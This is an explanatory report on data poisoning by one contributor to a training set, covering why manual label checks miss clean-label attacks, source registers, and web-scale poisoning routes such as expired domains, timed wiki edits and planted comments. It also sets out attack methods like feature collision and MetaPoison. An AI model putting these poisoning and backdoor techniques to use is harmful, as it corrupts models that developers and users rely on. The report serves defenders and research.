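# Dataset Poisoning by One Contributing Source: What Manual Label Checks Miss and What Provenance and Auditing Add

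## What a training dataset is made of and what poisoning it means

A training dataset is the collection of examples from which a machine-learning model learns its task. For a model that sorts photographs, an example is an image with a label such as "dog" or "stop sign". For a language model, it is a piece of text. Most organisations get at least some of their examples from websites, vendors, volunteers or other models, and each individual supplier is a *source*.

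Data poisoning means changing training data on purpose so that the trained model misbehaves. The US standards agency NIST (2025) traces the first known poisoning attack to 2006 and describes an attacker who controls a subset of the training data and inserts or modifies examples there. Each example the attacker adds or changes is a *poison*. When a dataset draws on more sources, more people could poison it. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on tampered models, warns that any large dataset may contain adversarial content.

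### One photograph's way into a model

ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, is old, but its construction is unusually well documented. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) retraced it step by step. To find photographs of whippets, for example, ImageNet's makers searched for "whippet" and "whippet dog" on several search engines. Each photograph in the results already had a proposed label, the class used for the search. The photographer, the website and the search engine had therefore all influenced the example before any labeller saw it.

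Paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace then labelled the images. They saw a grid of candidates with a description of the class and selected those that contained a whippet. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), which rebuilt the test set by much the same method, used grids of 48 and included at least six images from the original collection to check each worker's care. Harder classes needed more votes. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), a Burmese cat might need five people for a good consensus and a plain "cat" far fewer. Workers were asked only to confirm or reject the given class, and they did not know what the other 999 classes were, so Tsipras and colleagues considered them unlikely to correct a search engine's mistakes.

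In one form of manual label inspection, people look at training examples and check that each one matches its label. This misses many errors. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) rechecked ImageNet's validation images with seven trained annotators and suggestions from several models, and found about 12% of the original labels wrong. They had to revise their guidelines repeatedly, and they doubt that anyone can finish such a job in one pass.

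The people who assemble the dataset then merge all sources into one pool. A script does the copying and shuffling, so they rarely look at single images at this point. They also discard each example's *provenance*, the record of where it came from, when someone collected it and what has happened to it since.

Finally, the training code draws examples from the pool in small batches and adjusts the model. Assemblers usually run this step themselves, though some hire an outside firm. They hold back some images as a test set, measure the model's accuracy on those images, and put the model to use if the accuracy is high enough.

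### What a classifier learns

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. To the computer, a photograph is a long row of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel. A neural network passes this row through a series of layers, and Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, write the work of one layer as

a_i = φ(w_i · a_{i−1} + b_i)

Here a_{i−1} is the row of numbers from the previous layer, w_i and b_i are the layer's adjustable weights and constants, and φ is a simple non-linear function. The outputs a_i are the layer's activations.

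The activations just before the network's final layer are its *features*, a condensed description of the image. Inception-v3, a widely used image network, has 2,048 of these features, so it represents each photograph as a point in a 2,048-dimensional space. Images that the network treats alike lie close together in that space. The final layer divides the space into regions, one for each class, and the border between two regions is the *decision boundary*. The network classifies a new photograph as a dog if its point falls in the dog region.

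Nobody draws the boundary by hand. A loss function measures how far the model's answer on an example lies from the label, and training searches for the weights θ that make the average loss over all n examples as small as possible:

minimise (1/n) · Σ L(x_i, y_i, θ)

where x_i is an image and y_i its label. In this average, one example among 100,000 counts for a hundred-thousandth. Its effect on the weights can be much larger than that. As Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, point out, the usual loss functions give the greatest weight in each update to examples that the model still gets wrong. An ordinary dog among other dogs soon has almost no influence, while an oddly placed example goes on shifting the boundary until it lies on the side that its label demands.

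A human checker compares images by what they show, but the network compares them by their features. An image that looks like a parrot to any person can therefore have nearly the same features as one particular image of a dog. An attack called feature collision is based on this.

Training a large network from random weights takes a lot of computation, so many teams start with a network that somebody else has trained and retrain only its last layer, or last few layers, on their own classes. This is called *fine-tuning*, or transfer learning, and it can take a few hours on a single graphics processor. If the earlier layers stay fixed and an attacker has a copy of them, the attacker can calculate in advance where an altered image will land in feature space.

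### Language models learn in stages

A language model learns to continue text. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. During *pretraining*, the model predicts each token from the ones before it. Nobody needs to label the text, because the right answer is the token that comes next.

The open model Olmo 3 was trained on a mix of about 6 trillion tokens, and *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that developing this base model took over 90% of all the computing used. *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion tokens for another model. Someone reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need roughly 70,000 years to finish them. About 70% of those tokens came from Nemotron, a family of datasets that the chipmaker Nvidia publishes. A single source can therefore supply most of a dataset and can itself be a mixture that someone else put together.

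Fine-tuning a language model means continuing its training on a smaller and more carefully chosen set, often pairs of an instruction and a good response. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes a model trained first on about 210 billion tokens, mostly filtered web text, and then on about 100 billion tokens of instruction and response pairs, where only the responses counted towards the loss. At that size the paper calls the second stage mid-training; fine-tuning sets are usually far smaller, but they often look the same. The response plays the same role as an image's label, and a checker can ask whether it is correct. That question often doesn't apply to a web page in the pretraining set.

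### What attackers want

In *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) illustrate an attacker's possible aims with a classifier that separates dogs from parrots. An attacker who wants general damage tries to make it fail on ordinary pictures of both, which NIST calls availability poisoning. The crude method is to swap the dog and parrot labels, which skews the whole decision boundary.

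Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, raised a classifier's error rate with a single poisoned image. They trained a support vector machine, an older and simpler kind of classifier, to tell two handwritten digits apart from 100 training images. They then added one image with a flipped label and adjusted its pixels step by step in the direction that raised the error most. In the runs they show, the error rate rose from 2–5% to 15–20%. That is a large increase from one image, but the image made up about 1% of the training set, and NIST notes that ordinary performance figures usually reveal such attacks.

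A *targeted attack* changes the model's answer on one chosen input and nothing else. The boundary moves just enough that the model classifies one particular dog as a parrot. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a retailer who wants a spam filter to catch a competitor's email. The retailer cannot edit the competitor's messages, but it can add to the filter's training data by emailing people inside the organisation that uses the filter. Test accuracy hardly changes, because the test set is unlikely to contain the targeted message.

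A *backdoor* is a behaviour that the model shows only when the input contains a certain pattern, called the *trigger*. Gu and colleagues built a traffic-sign recogniser that mistook stop signs with a sticker on them, such as a yellow Post-it note, for speed-limit signs, while its accuracy on ordinary images dropped by less than 1%. A backdoor works on many inputs, but once the model is in use, someone has to add the trigger to each one. Gu and colleagues assumed an attacker who runs the training and so has much more control than a contributor who only supplies data.

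The usual measure of a poisoning attack is its *attack success rate*, the share of trials in which the poisoned model does what the attacker wanted. In a targeted attack, a trial is typically one chosen input and one model trained to misread it. In a backdoor attack, a trial is one test input with the trigger added, so a single poisoned model yields thousands of trials. Percentages from the two kinds of attack are therefore not directly comparable.

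### Wrong labels and clean labels

The easiest way to make a model misclassify an image is to mislabel training images. A targeted attacker who controls the labels can add the chosen image to the training set under the wrong label. Someone planting a backdoor can paste the trigger onto assorted photographs and label them all "bird". Both are *wrong-label attacks*, in which the label contradicts what a person sees in the image.

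In a *clean-label attack*, every example still has the label that an honest checker would give it. The attacker alters only the content, within a *change limit*, such as a maximum shift of 2 for any pixel on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. *SAGE* (2026) describes these attacks as the stealthier type because each poisoned example agrees with its label.

Shafahi and colleagues introduced the term "clean-label", but it is still used loosely. Qiu (2022), in *A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning*, classifies their attack as "watermarking" and the attack by Biggio and colleagues as "clean-label", even though the latter starts from a flipped label. Checking what a paper's attacker did to the labels is safer than relying on the category alone.

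Checking labels long seemed like good protection because so many attacks needed false labels. Shafahi and colleagues observe that the attacker in most work before 2018 had some control over labelling, an assumption that excludes any dataset that human reviewers audit. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020) gives a slightly more qualified account, in which the early backdoor attacks changed the label "in some cases".

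The habit had a technical reason. Tsipras, Turner and Mądry ran the standard backdoor attack with only correctly labelled images, and it mostly failed. Even at 25% poisoning, the success rate passed 50% for just one class. The network can recognise a correctly labelled bird without using the pattern in the corner of the image. When a frog is labelled "bird", the pattern is the best clue to that label.

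The false labels that made the attack work also made the poisons easier to find. The same three researchers hid 100 mislabelled poisons among 50,000 training images. They trained a small classifier on 1,024 clean examples and used it to pick out the images whose labels fitted worst. The 300 most suspicious images included about 20 poisons, many of them plainly mislabelled, whereas a random 300 would have contained fewer than one on average. The filter missed about 80 poisons, but a person who finds 20 images labelled as birds with the same pattern in the corner knows that something is wrong. A *trusted reference set* is a collection, like those 1,024 examples, whose origin and labels the defender has verified. A *data audit* is a systematic test for signs of tampering, by example or by source.

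So the confidence in label checks had a basis, at least where honest mistakes are rare. At the error rate that Volkov and colleagues found, a set of 100,000 images would contain about 12,000 wrong labels even without an attacker, so finding one more would be weak evidence of an attack.

In 2006, Newsome, Karp and Song gave an early warning in *Paragraph* that correct labels are not enough. They studied Polygraph, which learns to recognise computer worms from samples of their traffic. Sound labelling, they wrote, could keep out mislabelled samples, but a worm's author could still add meaningless byte strings to genuine, correctly labelled worm traffic. Polygraph would then build those strings into its signature, and later copies of the worm could evade detection by leaving them out. By their analysis, a worm that Polygraph would otherwise have stopped at 0.5% of vulnerable machines could reach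 33%. Few contributors to a dataset have this attacker's advantage, because the worm's author writes every example of the worm.

### Ten contributors and 100 altered images

The running example in this report is a more modest attacker. Ten contributors supply 10,000 labelled images each, and the assembler merges them into a set of 100,000. One contributor slightly alters 100 of its images, which is 1% of its own share and 0.1% of the merged set. Every label stays correct.

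This attacker chooses which images it contributes and what their pixels are, but it cannot change the other 90,000 images. It can propose labels for its own images, but the assembler's checkers confirm or correct each one, so the attacker cannot count on a false label getting through. The assembler also chooses the network and the settings, and trains the model. This position is common. The University of Maryland page on the *Poison Frogs!* work gives the examples of malware databases and spam filters that accept data from unverified users, and of a hypothetical employee who submits a doctored ID photo for the company's face-recognition system.

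What the attacker knows is separate from what it controls. It may never see the other contributors' images, but it can collect similar ones, train a substitute model on them and design its poisons against that model. Cinà and colleagues describe this as the usual way to work around limited knowledge, and it works to the extent that the poisons also work on the real model.

Whether a hundred poisoned images are enough depends on the method. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, planted a backdoor in a handwritten-digit classifier without changing any labels, by adding a faint brightness ramp to images of one digit. They had to alter 20% to 40% of that digit's training images, and below 20% the success rate fell quickly. If the 100,000 images in the running example were divided equally into ten classes, 20% of one class would be 2,000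 images. That is twenty times the 100 images this attacker changes and about twice the number it probably holds in that class. Shafahi and colleagues, who targeted one chosen image at a time and needed no trigger, used 50 or fewer poisoned images.

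## List the sources and who can change each one

An attacker who needs only 50 or 100 images needs little access to a dataset. The defender's first task is therefore to list every source in a *source register*, with who can alter its examples and until when, and what share of the dataset it supplies.

The named supplier is rarely the only one who can change the data. A vendor's employees, freelancers and software suppliers may also be able to change it, and a website's content can come from its owner and often from commenters. A page that is harmless when the assembler inspects it can also change before somebody downloads it.

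### Links to images on other people's websites

Many large image datasets consist of web addresses rather than the images themselves. LAION-400M, released in 2021, lists about 400 million addresses, with a caption for each picture. Anyone training on it has to download the pictures from the original sites. Publishers choose this form because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, but it lets whoever controls an address on the day of the download decide which picture arrives.

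Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed that a stranger could exploit this cheaply. Hundreds of earlier papers had studied how poisoned data affects a model, but they assumed the attacker could get it into the dataset. When the owner of a web domain stops paying for it, the domain expires and anyone can buy it. The researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets in May and August 2022. They found that 0.71% of the images in LAION-400M were on expired domains, as were 1.51% of those in COYO-700M, a similar list of 747 million images. Not all of those domains were for sale, but an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of either dataset for $60 a year, or about 40,000 images in LAION-400M.

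Older lists are easier to poison because more of their domains have lapsed, but new ones aren't safe either. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release $1,000 would already have bought control of 0.1% of its images. People also keep downloading these lists for years. The team bought six lapsed domains from each dataset, logged the requests and counted more than 800 downloads it could have poisoned, though it returned an error message each time.

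To test whether so few images could matter, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the set, and trained a model that matches images with captions. The model misclassified the chosen image in 60% of trials. An attacker in this scenario can't edit captions, so the attack requires finding captions that already suit its purpose and swapping their pictures. Nobody checks 400 million pairs by hand, though a person who saw one of the altered pairs might well notice the mismatch.

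The team also looked for signs that somebody had already done this. In Conceptual Captions, a list of 3.3 million images for which they had the original files, they searched for domains that had changed both owner and pictures. They found one, now owned by a domain speculator who answered every request with an advertisement. They also checked several thousand domains in LAION-400M and found nothing malicious.

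Six of the datasets, including LAION-400M, now publish a fingerprint of each image's exact contents, and the most popular download tool has an option to check it. COYO-700M does not publish fingerprints, and three large datasets that came out after the paper's first version were also released without them.

### Public wikis

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and other editors undo most vandalism within minutes. But training sets use complete copies of the site, which Wikimedia makes twice a month for the English edition. An edit that is in place when the copying software reaches the article stays in that copy, even if an editor removes it from the live site ten minutes later.

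The software copied articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so Carlini and colleagues could predict when it would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. They combined the timing error with 18 months of records on how fast editors undo bad edits, and estimated that well-timed changes to 6.5% of English articles would get into a copy. The estimate was higher for 22 of the 35 other languages they examined, and reached 25.3% for one. The team made no edits to test these estimates, and expected bans and editing limits to keep a real attacker far below them. Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness. The paper proposes copying articles in random order or delaying each release, but does not list either as a change Wikipedia has made.

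Some unwelcome edits last much longer than a few minutes. In *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab reported finding Wikipedia articles that cited the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites.

A wiki's share of the text varies between datasets, so it has to be measured for each one. English Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words in the training set of BERT, a language model from 2018, but only 1.5% of the Pile, a later and more varied text collection.

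### Open web pages and their comment sections

A web page's owner can change it at any time and so, in a small way, can everyone who comments on it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment would end up in a language model's training data. The page has to accept comments, the software that extracts text from the page has to keep the comment, and the filters must not throw the page away. The estimate is the product of the three probabilities:

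P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(extraction keeps the comment) × P(page passes the filters)

Researchers scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies nearly all the text in most open pretraining sets, and found comments on 3.4% of them. On stored copies of such pages, they replaced real comments with their own, each about 37 words long, and ran the extraction software used for Dolma 3, the text collection behind Olmo 3. The software kept 71.9% of the inserted comments. Filters for length, repetition and similar properties then passed 28.8% of the pages, an English filter passed 40.4% of those, and a quality filter passed 47.1% of the remainder, or about 5.5% overall. Multiplying the three rates (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055) gives an estimate that an inserted comment would get through extraction and filtering on about 0.13% of pages.

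Graf and colleagues compare this 0.13% share of the archive with Wikipedia, which makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. The comparison slightly overstates the attacker's reach, because an attacker would have to try every page in the archive to poison 0.13% of it. The number of attempts is more informative. In experiments that the paper cites, 250 poisoned documents were enough for a backdoor. To get that many into the final set, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, of which only about 6,000 would have a comment section, and automated posting could manage that.

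The success rate would probably be lower in practice. In the paper's breakdown of about 373,000 pages with comments, 23% accepted a comment from someone without an account. If only those counted, the 0.13% would fall to about 0.03%. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real sites, so spam protection that isn't visible in a stored page could lower the rate further. Other developers' filters may also be stricter than the ones they tested. The filters they tested did little to single out planted comments, because they evaluate whole pages. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, not much more often than pages with planted ones.

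Advertisements failed as a way to insert text into Common Crawl. An attacker can buy space on thousands of sites through an advertising network, but Common Crawl stores each page without the advertisements, which the browser loads after the page opens. Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots in the archive. They then loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser and still found no text written by an advertiser, mostly because browsers keep advertisements in separate frames.

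The team also trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable weights) to test the comments' effect. Each poison praised one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault or Boeing over Airbus. For 20 new questions per pair of companies, the researchers measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to the answer favouring the attacker's company than to the same answer with the names swapped. Clean models did so 52% to 55% of the time before instruction tuning, the fine-tuning stage that teaches a model to follow requests. The table shows the percentage-point increase over a clean model of the same size when poison made up 0.001% or 0.1% of the training tokens.

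| Parameters | 0.001% poison, before tuning | 0.001% poison, after tuning | 0.1% poison, before tuning | 0.1% poison, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +1.8 | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +3.1 | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +4.2 | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +1.5 | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +2.3 | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Before tuning, the poison clearly worked. After tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the heavier dose's effect, and the two largest kept less than 15%. With only 20 questions for each pair of companies, a remaining gap of two or three points is weak evidence that any effect survived. Removing the question-and-answer markers makes the poison harder to filter out. This hardly changed the result before tuning, but the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on this version showed no effect after tuning.

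The 0.1% column probably overstates the effect comments could have. A 37-word comment is a small part of most pages, so poison in 0.13% of documents would be a much smaller share of the tokens. Today's large models are also hundreds of times bigger than any in this experiment, and it's unclear whether tuning would remove the effect in them too.

### Vendors, partner institutions and other models

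A paid vendor usually delivers a finished file, so outsiders have less opportunity to change it than to change a web page. But one person at the vendor with the right access may be able to change all of it, and recent security failures suggest that more people can have such access than the customer thinks. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that Scale AI, which supplies training data to large AI companies, kept project files for Meta, Google and xAI in online documents that anyone with the link could open, and that some of those documents were editable. The article reports no tampering.

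In 2026 attackers broke into Mercor, a vendor that hires doctors, lawyers and other specialists to produce training data, through a tampered version of the free software library LiteLLM. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that Meta suspended its work with Mercor and that OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations. The known damage is stolen information. Social Media Today's *Meta pauses all contracts with Mercor after breach* says the break-in "could have compromised data integrity", but gives no example of an altered training file. A register kept by one of Mercor's customers might have listed Mercor's staff and specialists, but probably not the maintainers of a library its engineers had installed.

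The same questions apply to partner institutions, such as a university or hospital that shares its own collection. An assembler who knows the people there may skip these questions, but the partner may have gathered part of its collection from the web or a vendor. In that case, the partner's entry should also list everyone who could alter those sources.

At least two parties influence text written by another model, the organisation that trained the model and whoever wrote the text it worked from. Developers now often have a model rewrite messy web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. To test whether poison survives this, Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase several hundred poisoned pages in the style of Wikipedia. Random characters meant to teach a model to answer with gibberish survived in 1.2% of pages, a trigger string for a backdoor in 6.7%, and claims that one company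 was better than another in 65.3%. Rewriting therefore removes most strange-looking poison, but a false statement in normal English has a good chance of surviving, and it then looks like the rewriting model's own work. The register should therefore name both the model and the source of its input.

### What has happened outside the laboratory

Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset when they wrote. There have been many attempts since, and press reports often describe them as successes. An attempt is proven data poisoning only if it changed what a trained model learned. It is much easier to demonstrate that a chatbot picked up a false answer from a live web search, but that doesn't prove its training data was poisoned.

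Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016, is an early case of users visibly spoiling a deployed system. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) recounts that Microsoft shut Tay down after 16 hours because exchanges with trolls had led it to post offensive messages. The trolls influenced Tay by talking to it directly, which is a much shorter route than going through a web archive.

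The best evidence for that longer route concerns propaganda. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta, by giving it the first sentence of a known article and letting it continue. The model reproduced a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times before the model's training data ended. The same method did not reproduce articles from Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages. The RT result shows that the model had memorised a piece of propaganda, but not that its ordinary answers changed or that anyone had planted the article to change them.

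*State Media Influences LLM Responses*, a summary of research on several commercial models, reports that Chinese state media strongly influence what models say in Chinese, because so much Chinese text on the web draws on official publications. A source register can record this as influence through open publishing at high volume.

The Pravda network has not yet been confirmed to have succeeded at poisoning a model. It published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), whose developers removed the network's domains from their training data. DFRLab found that the number of the network's English-language pages in Common Crawl grew from 37 in November 2024 to about 40,000 a year later. It says the network almost certainly aims to influence language models. DFRLab also expects the pages to skew future answers, but it could not test this because most of them are newer than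 Llama 3.1's training data. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested chatbots on 15 of the network's false stories and found that they repeated them in 33% of cases. This widely cited figure doesn't separate the effect of training from that of live searches, and heise online's *Poisoning training data* notes that such articles may reach chatbots through both.

Some people poison data in protest. Artists use Nightshade, a free tool that alters pictures so that image generators trained on them learn wrong associations. Poison Fountain, a campaign that began in January 2026, supplies faulty code for websites to serve to AI companies' crawlers. Futurism reports that its members work for major US AI companies. According to TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, filtering makes commercial models hard to poison. Neither Nightshade nor Poison Fountain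 has a measured effect on a commercial model, so both count as attempts.

Two cases involve live search. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) reports that a Reddit group with 46,000 followers got the AI summary in the search engine DuckDuckGo to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who invented a ranking of tech reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs and put it on a personal website. Google's chatbot repeated it within 24 hours. Despite the article's title, that speed suggests the chatbot found the page through search, because a developer needs far longer than a day to collect new pages and train a model on them. If the journalist deleted the page, the answer should soon disappear too, whereas a model that had learned the ranking in training would keep it.

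### A register for the ten contributors

In the running example, ten contributors supply 10,000 images each. Suppose that the images are animal photographs and that the assembler has asked every contributor where its pictures came from. The register might then look like this:

| Source | Share | Who can change its images | Until when | Most that one party can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. University laboratory | 10% | Staff and students with access to the shared folder | Assembler copies the folder | 10,000 |
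| 2. Museum | 10% | Museum staff, donors of photographs | Delivery | 10,000 |
| 3. Vendor A | 10% | Staff, freelancers, software suppliers | Delivery | 14,000 |
| 4. Vendor B | 10% | The same groups, and vendor A | Delivery | 10,000 |
| 5. Volunteer app | 10% | App's operators, anyone with an account | Export | 10,000 |
| 6. List of image links | 10% | Domain owners, buyers of lapsed domains | Download | 1,200 |
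| 7. Public wiki | 10% | Any editor | Wiki is copied | Unknown |
| 8. Web crawl | 10% | Site owners, users who post pictures | Crawl | 300 |
| 9. Image generator | 10% | Firm that runs it, suppliers of its training data | Images are generated | 10,000 |
| 10. Photo-sharing site | 10% | Site's staff, account holders | Delivery | 10,000 |

Vendor A could change 14,000 images because vendor B bought 4,000 of its pictures from vendor A. A list of ten names with 10% each would not have shown this. For the link list and the web crawl, the last column gives the number of images on the largest single website. The wiki's entry is "unknown", but the assembler could replace it with a number by counting how many of the images each editor uploaded.

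Every known figure in that column is above 100, the number of images that the attacker in the running example alters. Even an outsider might be able to alter that many. If the links in row 6 had lapsed at the same rate as those in COYO-700M, about 150 of them would lead to expired domains, though some of those might not be for sale. The attacker in the running example has an easier task because it can alter its own pictures before it delivers them, and its row would look as ordinary as the other nine.

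## How correctly labelled images can mislead a model

Because checkers confirm every label, the contributor in the running example can influence the model only through the pixels of its 100 altered images. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers developed several ways to do this, first against pretrained networks and then against networks trained from random weights. The current attacks described at the end of this section build on that work.

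### Feature collision

The method that Shafahi and colleagues published in 2018 involves three images. The *target* is the picture that the attacker wants the model to get wrong, say one particular dog. The *base* is an ordinary picture from the class that the attacker wants the model to answer instead, say a parrot. The poison is an altered copy of the base, and it enters the training set with its correct label, "parrot". The attacker finds it by solving

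p = argmin_x ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β · ‖x − b‖²

Here t is the target, b is the base, and f(x) stands for the features the network computes for an image x. The poison p is the image that minimizes the whole expression.

The first term is the squared distance between the poison and the target in feature space. It is small when the network's features for the altered parrot are almost the same as those for the dog. The second term is the squared distance between the poison and the base in pixels, and it is small when a person still sees the original parrot. The number β sets the balance between the two terms. A large β keeps the picture clean, but its features may remain far from the dog's. If β is small, the features match, but the parrot may look damaged.

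The search starts from the base image and alternates between two steps. The first changes the image's pixels to bring its features closer to the target's, and the second moves every pixel part of the way back towards the base.

### One parrot moves a boundary

A network with only two features, u and v, makes the effect easy to check by hand. Suppose two training images of parrots lie at (0, 0) and (0, 4), and two of dogs lie at (4, 0) and (6, 4). The final layer, like a support vector machine, draws the straight line that stays as far as possible from the nearest images on both sides, which here is u = 2. The target, an image of a dog outside the training set, lies at (3.2, 3.8), so the model correctly classifies it as a dog.

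The attacker now takes a third parrot picture, with features (0, 2). Unaltered, this picture would leave the line where it is. The attacker changes its pixels until its features are (3, 4), close to the target's, and the checker confirms that it shows a parrot. This point is on the dog side of the old line, so training has to move the line. The best new line is 2u − v = 5.

| Image | Features | Old line (dog if u is above 2) | 2u − v | New line (dog if 2u − v is above 5) |
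|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training parrot | (0, 0) | Parrot | 0 | Parrot |
| Training parrot | (0, 4) | Parrot | −4 | Parrot |
| Poison, labelled "parrot" | (3, 4) | Dog | 2 | Parrot |
| Training dog | (4, 0) | Dog | 8 | Dog |
| Training dog | (6, 4) | Dog | 8 | Dog |
| Target, a dog | (3.2, 3.8) | Dog | 2.6 | Parrot |
| Another new dog | (3, 0) | Dog | 6 | Dog |

The new line classifies all five training images correctly, and the poison and the two dogs are equally far from it (3/√5, or about 1.3). But the line has turned by about 27 degrees, and the target is now on the parrot side. The model still classifies the other new dog correctly.

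### 1,099 attacks on dogs and fish

To test the method, Shafahi and colleagues retrained only the last layer of the image network Inception-v3 to tell dogs from fish. The training set had 900 images of each. They ran the attack 1,099 times, each with a different test image as the target and a single poison image.

Every feature collision attack succeeded. The median confidence in the wrong answer was 99.6%, while accuracy on the test images fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%. The model's decision boundary rotated by 23 degrees on average. An earlier method by Koh and Liang, which used influence functions to estimate how changing one training example would alter a prediction, succeeded in 57% of cases on the same task. Feature collision still succeeded every time when no pixel could change by more than 2 on the scale of 0 to 255.

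The set-up favoured the attacker because the last layer had 2,048 weights to adjust and only 1,801 images to fit, so training could satisfy every label, even on an oddly placed image. Shafahi and colleagues point out that a 100% success rate isn't generally possible. They argue that a perfect fit is certain as long as there are fewer images than weights. With ten classes and the same features, the last layer would have about 20,000 weights. The running example has 100,000 images, far more than that, so training might leave a single poison image misclassified.

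### When the whole network is retrained

The attack weakened when Shafahi and colleagues let training change every layer of the network. They used a small network and CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 tiny training photographs in ten classes. One poison image, a frog altered to have the features of the target aeroplane, had no effect. The match had depended on flaws in the network's early layers, which further training with the label "frog" corrected. The network then grouped the poison with the other frogs again, and the target stayed with the aeroplanes.

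They then blended a faint copy of the target into each base image, at 30% opacity, so that poison and target shared features that training could not easily remove. They also made the poisons from many different base images. With 50 such poisons, or 0.1% of the dataset, about 60% of attacks made the network classify a bird as a dog. Attacks that aimed to make it classify an aeroplane as a frog succeeded 53% of the time with random targets and 70% of the time with the 50 aeroplanes that the network had recognised least confidently. In these attacks, training shifted the target's features across the decision boundary, which itself hardly moved.

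Overlaying another picture at 30% opacity changes an image much more than shifting each pixel value by 2. Shafahi and colleagues describe the overlay as unnoticeable for only some targets.

### Surrounding the target

Feature collision also requires a copy of the victim's network. An altered parrot image whose features match the dog's in one network may have very different features in another. In *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019) surrounded the target in feature space with several poisons rather than trying to match its exact position.

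They proved that if the target's features are a weighted average of the poisons' features, any linear boundary that puts all the poisons in one class puts the target there too. A linear classifier gives each point a score, and the score of an average is the average of the scores, so if every poison scores above zero, the target does too. In the two-feature example, the target is exactly halfway between the poisons at (3, 5) and (3.4, 2.6), so no straight line can have both poisons on one side and the target on the other.

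The attacker trains several substitute networks and designs the poisons to surround the target in all of them, which makes the poisons more likely to surround it in a network the attacker has never seen. Zhu and colleagues report success rates above 50% against such unseen networks with 1% of the training set poisoned. Surrounding the target is a looser aim than feature collision, and it also left fewer traces in the images. When Zhu and colleagues used feature collision to disguise a fish as a hook, parts of the fish became visible in the altered hook images.

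### The attack as a two-level problem

An attacker who uses feature collision places the poison near the target and relies on training to do the rest. What the attacker actually wants is a certain behaviour from the finished model, and that can be written down directly:

choose the changes Δ to minimise L(x_t, y_wrong, θ*(Δ))

where θ*(Δ) are the weights that minimise (1/N) · Σ L(x_i + Δ_i, y_i, θ)

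The first line is the attacker's aim, a low loss on the target x_t under the wrong label. The second line is the victim's ordinary training, with the correct labels y_i. The attacker can't change any pixel by more than the limit ε, and Δ_i is zero for every image the attacker doesn't control.

To decide whether to make a pixel lighter or darker, the attacker has to know how the change would affect the model's weights after a whole training run. Biggio and colleagues could calculate this for a support vector machine with 100 training images. For a deep network, the exact calculation is infeasible because it would require tracing the effect of each pixel through every step of training.

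Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, looked only two steps ahead. Each training step uses the gradient ∇L, a list of numbers that gives, for every weight, how the loss changes when that weight increases slightly. Training subtracts a small multiple α of it:

θ₁ = θ₀ − α · ∇L_train(θ₀)

θ₂ = θ₁ − α · ∇L_train(θ₁)

Huang and colleagues adjusted the poisons to lower the target's loss under the wrong label at θ₂. Poisons designed on one network at one stage of training did not work well on others, so the researchers averaged over 24 networks at different stages and regularly restarted each one from new random weights.

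MetaPoison changed each pixel value by at most 8 and slightly shifted the picture's colours. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, or 500 images, networks trained from random weights misclassified the target image in 40% to 90% of trials, depending on the network and the pair of classes. In the same test, poisons made by feature collision never succeeded. Most of the drop in MetaPoison's success came as the poisoned share fell from 1% to 0.1%. When the victim only fine-tuned an existing network, about 25 poisons were enough for 100% success.

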